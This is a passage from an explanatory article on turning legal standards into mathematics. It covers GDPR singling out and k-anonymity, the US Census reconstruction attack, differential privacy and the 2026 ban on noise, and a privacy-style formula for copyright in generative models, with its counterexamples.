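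The condition has to be weak, or critics could say that the technique failed only because the test was too strict. Cohen and Nissim therefore try to choose assumptions that favour the techniques they test.

| Modelling choice | Favourable to k-anonymity? |
|---|---|
| The dataset is a random sample of independent people | Yes, real data are often harder to protect |
| The attacker has no outside information about the people in the dataset | Yes, real attackers often do |
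| The attacker must beat a baseline | Yes, it excuses isolation by luck |
| Records must match in every column | Yes, many publishers apply k-anonymity to only some columns |
| The baseline depends on the predicate's weight | No |
| Any predicate counts, however artificial | No |

Cohen and Nissim acknowledge that making the baseline depend on weight expands their definition. They defend this choice well, since without it a process that publishes a complete record 20% of the time would pass. Allowing any predicate is more debatable. They reason that regulators accept "small or large" collections of traits as identifying, so the complexity of the predicate shouldn't matter. But their general attack picks people out with a random mathematical function of their records, and it isn't obvious that Recital 26 covers a description that nobody would use to recognise a person.

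### The student-privacy analysis

An earlier project mathematically formalised the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), an American law that restricts what schools may disclose about students. FERPA was easier to formalise than the GDPR because its regulations describe the attacker in some detail, as a reasonable person in the school community who has no personal knowledge of the relevant circumstances. The GDPR only mentions singling out in passing.

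In *Bridging the Gap between Computer Science and Legal Approaches to Privacy* (2018), Nissim and other colleagues turned this description into a cryptographic game in which an attacker sees a release and tries to guess private information about a student. The release is safe if the attacker does little better than someone without access to that student's information. They argued that differential privacy meets this standard under many readings of FERPA.

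That conclusion is about sufficiency, so the assumptions have to be unfavourable to the technique. To show that differential privacy is good enough, the model should give the attacker at least as much knowledge and power as any plausible reading of the law would. The attacker should have as little as possible when the aim is to show that k-anonymity isn't good enough, so the same definition would rarely suit both purposes.

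### Did the regulators mean something else?

The regulators can't have meant singling out to refer to the released table instead of the original dataset. That reading would make the 2014 verdict on k-anonymity correct by definition, because every record in a k-anonymous table has at least k−1 matches, so nobody can isolate one. But it would also let a hospital pass by printing every patient's complete record twice.

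Singling out could also be defined as whatever k-anonymity prevents, which would make the official verdicts part of the definition. Cohen and Nissim reply that the Working Party gave no mathematical analysis for its verdicts, and that defining privacy by particular techniques has a poor record. Many laws treated data as safe once names and similar details were removed, and researchers later re-identified people in such data. The reply is persuasive, especially since the Working Party itself expected further research to reveal new risks. Its opinion was also only advice, and a court could have disagreed with it.

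A harder objection is that isolating a record may not identify anyone. The attacker in the example above has a 41% chance of having described exactly one woman, but doesn't know whether it worked, and has learned nothing about her that the table didn't already show about all five. Cohen and Nissim answer that isolation can help cause greater harm, such as linking the record to other data or treating the person differently. That is true, but a step that could help identify someone isn't always a means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them.

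### An attack on real data

*Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Aloni Cohen, 2022) made the practical risk clearer by introducing "downcoding", which recovers some of the detail that a publisher removed. Downcoding works against software that removes no more detail than necessary and chooses from a fixed hierarchy of categories.

Suppose the software can replace an exact age with a five-year band or, if that isn't enough, a ten-year band. To keep the table as useful as possible, it uses the narrowest band it can. It publishes a group of two people aged 30 to 39. If both had been aged 30 to 34, or both 35 to 39, it would have published the narrower band, so one person must be in each half of the range. The attacker can now isolate either of them with certainty, where the general attack would have succeeded half the time.

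Cohen also examined a k-anonymised dataset about students on edX, an online-course platform. Cohen compared it with public LinkedIn profiles, re-identified three students, and found that thousands more were potentially vulnerable. edX had claimed that the dataset complied with FERPA.

This attack identified only three students, but it partly answers the objection about isolation because it ended with real names. It relied on outside information and on details of how edX had applied k-anonymity, so it doesn't show that the theoretical attack alone would have identified anybody. It does show that people can exploit such weaknesses in practice, and the theorem adds that the weakness isn't just one publisher's mistake.

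### Anonymous to whom?

The September 2025 decision of the Court of Justice of the European Union in *EDPS v SRB* makes the first premise of the legal theorem less certain. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular for comments. It sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

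The Court held that pseudonymised data are personal data for a recipient only if that recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. But the SRB could identify the commenters, so it had to tell them about Deloitte when it collected their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them from the codes.

This conflicts with part of the 2014 opinion, which treated individual-level data as personal for any party as long as the original records existed. It also creates a difficulty for Cohen and Nissim, because it suggests that being able to isolate a record doesn't always make a person identifiable. A code can distinguish one person's comments from everyone else's, yet the Court accepted that such data may be anonymous for a recipient who can't tell whose code it is.

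The theorem gives a stronger reason to doubt that a k-anonymous table is anonymous when an organisation publishes it. Anyone might then obtain the table, including people with outside information, so the publisher can't rely on limits to what one recipient knows or can do. A hospital that sends the table to one research team under strict controls has a better argument that the data are anonymous for that team.

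Commentators disagree on how far this should go. A law firm's commentary in the National Law Review notes that a persistent identifier can let a company track or target someone without learning their name, and suggests using singling out to keep the company responsible. Cohen and colleagues argue that regulations should assume as little as possible about who will use a data release and how. That principle is hard to reconcile with a test that depends on the recipient.

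The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party, has followed the Court's direction. Its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) were open for comment until 30 October 2026. According to *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026), the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another under the guidelines. This can be difficult to assess for genetic data, because even if an organisation avoids sending a dataset to the relatives of the people in it, a recipient may still be able to identify someone by using a relative's genetic information from elsewhere.

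The EDPB has also warned that measures to anonymise data in one case might not be enough in others. Its chair, Talus (2026), gave this warning in a May 2026 letter about the European Commission's plan for Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share anonymised search data with competing search engines. In an earlier release of search data, in 2006, the internet company AOL published 20 million search terms from over 650,000 users with numbers in place of their names, and people soon identified some of the users from their searches.

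### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. The Commission also wanted the power to set criteria for when pseudonymised data stop being personal for certain organisations.

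The EDPB and the EDPS objected in a joint opinion in February 2026 that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as quoted in IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. They also thought the Commission shouldn't decide what counts as personal data after pseudonymisation, because that decision would determine where data protection law applies.

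Later that month, a compromise text for the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed both proposals. The D9+ business federations (2026), from eleven EU countries, complained that this would undermine the attempt to simplify the law. The digital-rights network EDRi welcomed the removal, but its *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) also opposes a new explanatory note on the subject, because organisations can often re-identify people in pseudonymised data by combining it with other sources.

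The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the existing definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), had included a provision on passing pseudonymised data to someone who has, or can obtain, the means to identify people. A recipient-based test is most likely to go wrong in this situation, since data that are anonymous for one company may not stay with that company.

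Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the EDPB would give technical and legal guidance on applying pseudonymisation and anonymisation consistently. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations on a final text can begin only after that. Until negotiators agree on a text, the GDPR's original definition remains in force, as does Recital 26, which refers to singling out without defining it.

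## Confidentiality in the United States census

The US Census Bureau has to decide what its confidentiality law means every time it publishes a table. For the 2020 census it adopted differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the published figures. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which the Bureau belongs to, banned the technique, although the confidentiality law hadn't changed.

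### What the law requires of a table

Title 13 of the US Code requires people to answer the census and restricts what the Census Bureau may do with their answers. Section 9, as quoted in *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork and colleagues, 2026), forbids "any publication whereby the data furnished by any particular [individual] can be identified". The section also protects businesses. A Bureau employee who violates it can go to prison for up to five years.

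The Census Bureau clearly can't publish somebody's census form, but it is less clear what the law requires of a table of counts, which contains no names. Suppose a table for one census block, the smallest area in the published data, shows exactly one Asian woman aged 61. Her neighbours can tell who she is, but they probably already knew her sex, race and rough age. Another table might show that all 40 residents of a block are white. Nobody stands out in that table, but anyone with a list of the block's addresses can use it to learn the race of everyone living there.

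If the law forbids both tables, the Bureau can publish very little about small areas, but if it allows both because they contain no names, the Bureau can publish almost any table without names. Section 9 doesn't specify who might do the identifying, what else they know, or how sure they have to be. A separate federal law on confidential statistics uses the standard of whether someone's identity can be "reasonably inferred", and the GDPR's test covers means of identification "reasonably likely to be used", but Title 13 has no such qualifier. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the Supreme Court read Title 13 strictly and refused to give local governments the Bureau's address lists. That case was about raw records, so it didn't settle how much a table may reveal.

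### Rebuilding the 2010 records

Desfontaines explains in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau relied mainly on a technique called swapping from 1990 to 2010. It selected households at random in small areas, where people are easiest to recognise, and exchanged their records with those of other households before making the tables. According to Desfontaines, the Bureau kept the details secret to make attacks harder to design.

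The Bureau also assumed that combining individual records into tables gave people some protection. Researchers led by John Abowd, the Bureau's chief scientist at the time, tested this by trying to reconstruct individual records from the 2010 tables.

Each published count can be written as an equation about the residents of an area. For example, one table for a block with three residents might list a woman of 34, a man of 36 and a woman of 61. Another might give race by broad age group, with two white people in their thirties and one Asian person over 60. Only one set of records fits both tables, and it shows that the 61-year-old woman is Asian, which neither table reveals alone. An attacker can then find her name by searching a commercial database for a woman of 61 with an address on that block.

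The Bureau's researchers did this for the whole country, then compared the results with the confidential records.

| Result | Share of the 2010 population |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt record matches a real one on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity | 46% |
| Same, but age may be a year out | 71% |
| Commercial data supply a name | 45% (138 million people) |
| Commercial data supply a name, and the census records confirm the match | 17% (52 million people) |
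| Confirmed matches if the attacker's names and ages are as good as the Bureau's | 58% (179 million people) |

Only 38% of the matches made with commercial data were correct, and an outsider without the census records wouldn't have known which ones. The Markup, a technology news site, still described the result as a wake-up call for the Bureau.

### How much was chance?

In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), the demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper compared the experiment to a drug trial without a control group. The Bureau had counted its matches but hadn't worked out how many it would have got by guessing.

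In a crowded block, a random guess often matches a real resident. Suppose 100 people live there and 170 combinations of sex and age are equally likely. A record invented at random then has about a 45% chance of matching at least one resident, compared with about 6% in a block of ten people. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated realistic blocks and found that about 53% of invented people matched a real person's age and sex. If they also gave each invented person the block's most common race and ethnicity, about 41% would match on all four characteristics, not far below the Bureau's 46%. Cohen and Nissim's baseline for guessed birthdays also corrects for chance matches.

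The Bureau's researchers published a fuller reply in 2023. Using 34 of the 2010 tables, they found that in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fitted the published figures once ages were grouped into 38 bands. An attacker could verify this from the tables alone. Some people in these blocks were the only one of their sex and age in their block and differed in race or ethnicity from the local majority. An attacker with good information on names, addresses and ages could infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy.

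This answers the objection about chance well, because guessing the most common race in the block would, by construction, be wrong for all of those 3.4 million people. They were only about 1% of the population, but the law protects "any particular" individual, so the small percentage is a weak defence.

Other critics doubted that the attack mattered even if it worked. One contributor to *an urgent puzzle* (2021), a discussion on a statistics blog, called the threat ridiculous. The contributor argued that an attacker must first buy a database with the person's name, age, address and date of birth, then do a formidable calculation, all to make an educated guess about the person's race, which the surname may already reveal. For many people the surname does indicate race. But the argument is better about harm than about the statute, which doesn't exempt facts that somebody could have guessed.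 The argument also doesn't cover census answers that a surname gives no hint of, such as how the members of a household are related.

### The 2020 privacy budget

According to Desfontaines, the Bureau tried several defences against the attack and chose differential privacy because it preserved the most useful data. For the redistricting data, which states use to draw electoral districts, the Bureau set the total $\varepsilon$, often called the privacy-loss budget, at 19.61. A larger $\varepsilon$ means weaker privacy. The Bureau allocated 17.14 of the total to data about people and 2.47 to data about housing units.

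The software worked from the top down, taking noisy counts for the country, then states, counties and so on, and adjusting the counts for smaller areas to add up to those for the larger ones. The Bureau divided the budget for data about people as follows.

| Level | Share of the budget |
|---|---|
| Country | 2.5% |
| State | 35% |
| County | 11% |
| Tract (usually a few thousand people) | 17% |
| Group of blocks | 31% |
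| Block | 4% |

Block counts are therefore much less reliable than county counts. This is less of a problem for anyone who adds many blocks together, because much of the noise cancels out.

The Bureau added no noise to the total population of each state, which determines its seats in the House of Representatives. It also added no noise to the number of housing units in each block or the number of facilities of each type, such as prisons and dormitories. It did add noise to the number of people living in each block, which had been exact in 2010.

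Noise can turn a small count negative, and the Bureau removed negative counts before publication, which biased small counts upward. If noise of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 is equally likely, a true count of zero still averages zero after the noise is added. Changing the negative results to zero raises that average to 0.6. Since the totals still have to add up, the counts for larger groups fall to offset the increase. At a National Academies workshop on trial versions of the data, one speaker attributed the bias in those versions to this step and not to differential privacy itself.

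An $\varepsilon$ of 17.14 is nearly worthless as a guarantee about everything in the release at once. Apart from rare exceptions, changing one person's record could multiply the probability of a given result by up to $e^{17.14}$, or about 28 million. In the worst case, somebody who thought there was a 1% chance that a neighbour was Asian could become practically certain of it.

The protection for particular facts is stronger. For example, which block a person lives in, within a group of neighbouring blocks, affects only the block-level counts. The Bureau measures privacy loss in a related unit, $\rho$, which totals 2.56 for the data about people, and $\varepsilon$ grows roughly with the square root of $\rho$. Converting the 4% share allotted to blocks gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 3.2 and a factor of at most 24. The Bureau's 2023 study also found through testing that the new system resisted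 the reconstruction attack, which the formal guarantee alone wouldn't have established.

The value of $\varepsilon$ can't be derived from the mathematics alone. The Bureau used 12.2 for its April 2021 trial data, then raised it to 19.61 after users complained about accuracy. It chose settings so that in areas of at least 500 people, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group would be within five percentage points of the original figure at least 95% of the time. It based that target on the needs of redistricting and voting-rights law. A legal theorem that a differentially private census complies with Title 13 would need a premise about how large $\varepsilon$ may be, and Title 13 doesn't contain one.

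Bureau officials now say much the same. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reports that Michael Hawes of the Bureau told a statistics conference in August 2026 that finding the right balance "is inherently a policy decision". Hart, who runs the Data Foundation, a non-profit that promotes the use of public data, told the same session that $\varepsilon$ had been one of several "masked" policy decisions, because the Bureau's staff had long presented it as a technical matter. He has a point, although the rate of swapping in earlier censuses was also a policy decision, and the Bureau kept it secret.

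### Alabama's lawsuit and the redistricting data

Alabama sued the Commerce Department in March 2021, before the redistricting data came out. The Bureau must give each state population tabulations for drawing districts, and Alabama argued that figures deliberately altered for differential privacy don't count as tabulations. It also objected to the data's late delivery. In June 2021 a panel of three federal judges ruled that the challenge to differential privacy was premature, since nobody could yet tell whether the final data would harm anyone. Alabama dropped the case that September.

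Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* records that a court dismissed this later challenge to the 2020 census in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had sued too late, and dismissed a revised complaint in July because they lacked standing. The plaintiffs have appealed to the Supreme Court. In the Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, the government asks the justices to uphold the dismissal on standing and timeliness. It presents the standing question as one about imputation, the practice of filling in missing census answers, rather than noise. None of these rulings decides whether Title 13 requires or permits differential privacy.

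To measure the system's effect on districts, Christopher Kenny and colleagues (2021) drew simulated districts with the Bureau's trial data. They found that the system tended to undercount racially or politically mixed precincts. It also made it impossible to verify that districts had equal populations. Courts have required almost exact equality for congressional districts, but districts that differ by one person on paper could differ by many more in reality. Even with the noise, the researchers could predict individual voters' race from their names and addresses.

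Aloni Cohen, Moon Duchin and colleagues found more reassuring results using reconstructed data for Texas. Mapmakers could still balance populations well enough, and experts could still detect racially polarised voting, which voting-rights cases often depend on. Noise that looks alarming in one block mostly disappears in a district of many thousands of people.

The disagreement is partly about what to compare the published data with. Districts with exactly equal populations in the published data were never exactly equal in reality, because census takers miss some people and count others twice. Swapping also added errors. Kenny and colleagues later compared swapping with differential privacy and found that the finished 2020 data were about as accurate as swapping would have made them. They also found that the errors were generally no larger than others in the census, although they could be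 substantial in places with few people. Desfontaines thinks differential privacy upset people partly because it made the inaccuracy impossible to ignore.

### The 2026 ban on noise

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26, 2026) took effect on 4 June. It applies to statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Both agencies should prefer "coarsening", which means publishing less detail by rounding, grouping or giving ranges, and may suppress figures as a last resort. They may not use "noise infusion", defined as adding random values to data, for any product.

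The order makes "accurate and objective information" the Department's primary objective and declares noise inconsistent with its policies, but it presents no evidence that coarsening is more accurate. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* says that noise had led to concerns that the statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, told the August conference that the order was meant as a "fairly blunt statement" that the Bureau will publish more or less what it collects. According to Brookings' *What's the noise?*, supporters also consider the older methods more transparent and easier to understand. Lack of transparency was a fair complaint about swapping, but it is a weaker one about differential privacy because the Bureau published its code and settings.

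The order effectively equates accuracy with the absence of added noise, but adding noise can change counts less than other methods do. Rounding counts to the nearest ten changes them by 2.5 on average. Adding noise of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability changes them by only 1.2, yet the order gives preference to the first method and bans the second. (This compares only accuracy, since the two methods don't give the same protection.) Economic Innovation Group's *a new threat to economic data* notes that for large groups, noise cancels out and the published figure is very close to the true one.

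The boundary between noise and coarsening isn't obvious either. The Bureau counts swapping as noise, along with synthetic data used as the final protection for a product. But Hart reports that the Bureau will still allow probabilistic rounding in some products, with case-by-case approval, though not in the 2030 census. This method might round a count of 7 to 5 with 60% probability and to 10 with 40% probability. Because the change is random, an ordinary reader would probably call it noise.

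Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, and six co-signatories, including Abowd and Aloni Cohen, argue that the order will make federal statistics less useful, less private or both. They also think its motive is political. They quote the Center for Renewing America, founded by the White House budget director Russell Vought, which objects in an explainer that differential privacy makes it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" even if the census asks about citizenship. The signatories reply that Title 13 requires the Bureau to conceal this sort of information. They also accuse the Department of bypassing legally required procedures. Bureau officials deny that the policy has political aims, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026).

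The explainer's complaint seems inconsistent with the statute, regardless of the Department's motives. But the order leaves the statute's protection in place. It provides that nobody should interpret it to conflict with other law, and the Bureau's leaders told the conference that their reading of Title 13 hasn't changed. Keeping the same level of protection without noise would require them to publish less. Hawes told the audience there would be "unavoidable" consequences.

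### The brewery example

Dwork and colleagues also argue that coarsening can fail to protect anyone. Their example extends one by the economist Nathan Goldschlag. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Publishing the number of brewery employees in North Bend would reveal one firm's answer, so the Bureau publishes only totals that cover two firms. The employee numbers below are invented.

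| | Brewery | Bottling company | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | 24 | 9 | A = 33 |
| South Bend | 15 | 6 | B = 21 |
| Published total | C = 39 | D = 15 | |

These four totals alone don't reveal how many employees each firm has. They would be the same if the North Bend brewery had 20 employees, its bottling company 13, the South Bend brewery 19 and its bottling company 2. If every firm has at least one employee, the North Bend brewery could have anywhere from 19 to 32.

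The Bureau now publishes one more table, on publicly owned companies. There is one in each town, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottling company, so it again combines them into a county total, E = 30. Adding C and E counts the North Bend brewery twice and each of the South Bend firms once. Subtracting B removes the South Bend firms, which leaves

$$\text{North Bend brewery} = \frac{C+E-B}{2} = \frac{39+30-21}{2} = 24.$$

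The other three follow by subtraction: 33 − 24 = 9, 39 − 24 = 15 and 30 − 24 = 6. Each table was harmless on its own, and none identified a firm. A statistician who checked only that every total covered at least two firms would have approved all five. The 2010 census tables failed in the same way on a much larger scale.

Dwork and colleagues conclude that without noise, elementary calculations destroy confidentiality. This is slightly overstated, because the order also allows rounding, and their example only groups firms together. If the Bureau rounded all five totals to the nearest ten, it would publish 30, 20, 40, 20 and 30. An attacker could then work out only that the North Bend brewery has between 18 and 26 employees. Here too, Title 13 doesn't specify whether that range is wide enough to comply.

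Adding noise doesn't guarantee confidentiality either. If each exact total were off by at most two, an attacker could still find the brewery's figure to within three employees. But differential privacy lets an agency track the total privacy loss across its tables, whereas with rounding it has to search for revealing combinations of figures itself. A national statistics office publishes billions of figures, so it can easily miss some. Hart lists what will replace formal privacy accounting among the Bureau's open questions.

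### Effects on published data

The order applies only to new products. The Bureau won't revise the 2020 census, and it can keep using internal files that already contain noise as long as it adds no more. Most of its economic indicators already rely on suppression and won't change. The Quarterly Financial Report will go back to suppression, and the Bureau is looking for a replacement for the noise in County Business Patterns, the data that inspired the brewery example. For now, the Bureau will keep the noise in its statistics linking workers to employers, because about a dozen states require it in their agreements to supply the data.

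The clearest effect so far has been on the American Community Survey, which provides annual figures on income, housing, language and dozens of other subjects. On 4 August the Bureau announced an indefinite delay to the 2025 estimates. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations that use census data, wrote to the commerce secretary that this was "a direct result" of the order. The Census Bureau (2026) then scheduled the data for 29 October, covering areas with at least 65,000 people, with a shorter set of figures for areas with at least 20,000. In early December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards publishing the five-year estimates, which cover much smaller places, in January 2027 rather than the usual December, although it isn't clear how much of this delay is due to the order. The Bureau doesn't expect the first five-year file that fully complies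 with the order until 2029.

Accounts conflict on what users will lose. Hart, who attended the August session, reports that no statistical products will end because of the order. Talking Points Memo, relying on notes from audience members, reports that officials confirmed they would withdraw entire data sets. Both could be partly right if a survey continues under the same name but loses many of its tables.

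Small places could lose the most detail, because one resident's answers stand out more in a small total. *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), from the Association of Public Data Users (APDU), notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants. Schools there may get counts only for five- or ten-year age bands, though they need the number of children of each age. APDU also notes that even some critics of the 2020 method are worried about the order.

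The largest decisions concern the 2030 census. Wang (2026) reports in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* that states may get less detailed data for redistricting. States build districts out of blocks, so a table that merges or hides small blocks could be harder for mapmakers to use than a noisy one. In its 2023 study, the Bureau found that suppression made the data unusable for redistricting where it gave even partial protection against reconstruction. The Bureau plans to release a trial data set without noise in mid-2027 and take public comments on it before deciding how to protect the 2030 results.

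## A privacy-style formula for copyright infringement

In 2023 three computer scientists proposed a formula for copyright that resembles differential privacy, the technique at the centre of the census dispute. Generative models, which produce text or images from a prompt, learn from huge collections that include copyrighted works, and they sometimes reproduce those works. The researchers wanted a mathematical guarantee that this would almost never happen. Legal scholars objected that the formula didn't match copyright law, and another computer scientist then showed that a model could satisfy the formula and still reproduce its training data word for word.

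### What a court asks

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for infringement under US law: copyright protects the material, the defendant copied it, and no exception such as fair use applies.

Plaintiffs can prove copying indirectly by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar in their original elements. This test appears in the Ninth Circuit's *17.17 Copying—Access and Substantial Similarity*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states. A "striking" similarity can be enough without proof of access. The defendant can respond by proving independent creation, because two poets who have never read each other's work may write the same poem without infringing.

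| Question | How much judgement it takes |
|---|---|
| Did the defendant have access? | Little: it is mainly a question of fact |
| Does copyright protect the shared material? | A good deal: the court must separate original expression from ideas, facts and methods, which anyone may use |
| Is the similarity substantial? | A great deal: it depends partly on how an ordinary person responds to the two works |
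| Is the use fair? | A great deal: courts weigh four factors, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market |

Copyright protection also varies in strength. According to Haviv and colleagues, a news article that mainly reports facts is protected only against near-exact copying. A novelist can object to a book that takes distinctive characters and plot, even if every sentence is different.

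### Staying close to a model that never saw the work

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, call their condition near access-freeness. For each copyrighted work $C$ in the training data, they imagine a "safe" model that learned without access to $C$. If the safe model produces something like $C$, it does so by luck, like the second poet. The real model $p$ must never be much more likely than the safe model to produce any given output. In the strictest version, for every prompt $x$, output $y$ and work $C$,

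$$p(y \mid x) \leq 2^{k}\,\text{safe}_C(y \mid x).$$

The parameter $k$ is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the permitted ratio. The same limit applies to any set of outputs, including everything that a court would find substantially similar to $C$. We can therefore use the formula without defining substantial similarity, as long as the safe model would very rarely produce something similar.

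Suppose the safe model has a one-in-a-million chance, or about $2^{-20}$, of writing a certain jingle. With $k = 10$, the real model's chance is at most about one in 1,000. With $k = 20$, the real model could write the jingle every time, so the formula gives no protection. Longer works are easier to protect. If the safe model's chance of writing a particular poem is $2^{-200}$, then even with $k = 100$ the real model's chance is at most $2^{-100}$, effectively zero.

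Vyas and colleagues also show how to build such a model. One method splits the training data in two, so that each work appears in only one half, and trains a model on each half. For every possible output, it takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\min\{q_1(y \mid x),\, q_2(y \mid x)\}}{Z(x)}.$$

Suppose the first model outputs one memorised poem half the time, the second outputs a different poem half the time, and both otherwise output the same ordinary text. Each poem has a probability of about zero in one of the models, so the combined model outputs neither. The ordinary text becomes twice as likely as in either original model, so $k = 1$.

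They tested a related method on small images, after adding many copies of two pictures to the training data. With a threshold of $k = 500$, it rejected 3.5% of the original model's images, and none of 2,000 images from the resulting model copied either picture. They estimated the safe model's chance of generating one exact image at around $2^{-7680}$, so the chance remains negligible even when multiplied by $2^{500}$. But that estimate covers only exact copies, and a court would also count close imitations, which are more likely to occur by chance.

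Developers can easily choose a $k$ that is too large. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a text generator that uses a version of the formula, with an allowance that grows with every token (a word or part of a word). In *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, Vijayavallabh (2026) calculates that a 200-token answer has an allowance of about 870 bits at the developers' setting. The safe model's chance of writing a typical protected passage of 50 tokens is about $2^{-230}$, so with that allowance the formula doesn't limit the generator's chance of copying the passage. The allowance was too large to protect any of the 758 passages that Vijayavallabh tested, though the generator wouldn't necessarily copy them.

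Vijayavallabh proposes instead that the safe model write several drafts, for example eight, and that one be published. Any given text is then at most eight times as likely to appear as it would be in a single draft, so $k$ is 3 however long the text is. But the drafts can only be as good as what the safe model can write.

### Objections from copyright law

In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023), Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues argue that privacy-style formulas block some lawful uses and miss some unlawful ones.

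The formula blocks lawful uses because it measures information, whereas copyright protects expression. A film studio borrowed the premise of the play *Abie's Irish Rose*, in which a Jewish father and an Irish father quarrel and their children marry. A court held that the studio had taken only ideas. Vyas and colleagues expect $k$ to allow such borrowing, since borrowing a few bits of information is unlikely to infringe. But a page of facts from a biography may contain more information than a short poem, so a $k$ large enough to let a model use the facts could also let it copy the poem.

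Copyright also permits some copying of expression. The rap group 2 Live Crew took much of the lyrics and sound of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", and the Supreme Court held that their parody could be fair use. A developer might try to allow parodies by choosing a safe model that was trained on the song but learned only what the law permits. Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that this is difficult because the real model must stay close to the safe model for every work in the data, not just for this song. If one of those safe models was trained without the song, it will almost never generate the parody, and neither will the real model.

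The formula can miss unlawful copying when one work contains parts of another. Andy Warhol made 16 pictures based on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince. Suppose a developer removes the photograph from the training data, keeps Warhol's pictures, and calls the resulting model safe for the photograph. The model could still reproduce Goldsmith's expression and infringe her copyright. Vyas and colleagues anticipated this and said the developer should leave out everything that shares the protected content. That answers the objection in principle, but finding every adaptation and quotation in a huge dataset would be hard.

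Another objection is to the comparison with a safe model. Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann point out that someone who copied a work can't escape liability by arguing that they would otherwise have copied the same thing from somewhere else. Cohen (2025) agrees in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*. A model trained on a poem had access to it, so its developer can't claim independent creation by pointing to a safe model that might have written the same lines. Satisfying the formula can make infringing outputs rare, but it isn't a defense for those that occur. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes another test, based on what a model could have produced without a work, and acknowledges that this test can be stricter or looser than substantial similarity.

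Cohen is less persuaded by the claim that copyright can't be reduced to privacy, because nobody had proposed replacing copyright law with a formula. The goal was to find a sufficient condition for avoiding infringement. Such a condition can rule out some lawful outputs, but it fails if it allows infringing ones.

### Two models that satisfy the formula and copy

Cohen, who had earlier helped to show that k-anonymity permits singling out, tested near access-freeness for leniency and found two ways to defeat it.

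The first adds a lookup table to an ordinary model. The table pairs a complete copy of each work in the training data with a description of the work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. If a prompt matches a description, the model returns the work. Otherwise it writes as usual. Suppose exactly one poem in the data is about a lighthouse keeper's last night at work, and it falls in the first half. A user types that description, and the two-halves method combines the models.

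| Output | First model | Second model | Smaller of the two | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The poem | 1 | $2^{-200}$ | $2^{-200}$ | 1 |
| Anything else | 0 | Almost 1 in total | 0 | 0 |

The smaller probability is tiny for the poem but zero for everything else, so rescaling raises the poem's probability to 1. The method that removed two memorised poems in the earlier example now produces a model that outputs this one every time. On this prompt, the model satisfies the formula only with $k = 200$, which is too large to limit anything. The example therefore counts against the method used to build the model, but not against the formula with a small, fixed $k$.

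Cohen's second example does satisfy the formula with a small, fixed $k$. The safe model answers every prompt with a random 0 or 1, which can't infringe anything. The real model answers prompt $j$ with the $j$th bit of its training data. The safe model gives that answer half the time and the real model always does, so the ratio is 2 and $k$ is 1. A user who asks for bit 1, bit 2 and so on can reconstruct the data exactly. A 1,000-character poem, stored at eight bits per character, takes 8,000 prompts.

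Lowering $k$ only slows the user down. With $k = 0.1$, the real model can still give the correct bit about 54% of the time. A user who asks for each bit 5,000 times and takes the more common answer will almost certainly recover the whole poem. The formula limits each answer separately, so the total amount leaked can grow with every prompt, as privacy losses add up across census tables.

Cohen notes that a model could hide the same signal in more realistic output than the single bits of this example, which no company would sell as a chatbot. Cohen also discusses a less artificial attack, in which Li, Shen and Kawaguchi repeatedly asked an image model for a picture and kept the result closest to a copyrighted target. When they used the target's original caption as the prompt, the chance of an infringing image rose from 0.4% for a single attempt to 13.6%. They had altered the protection method,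 so this is good evidence of a weakness but not proof. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many practical settings.

### The clean room

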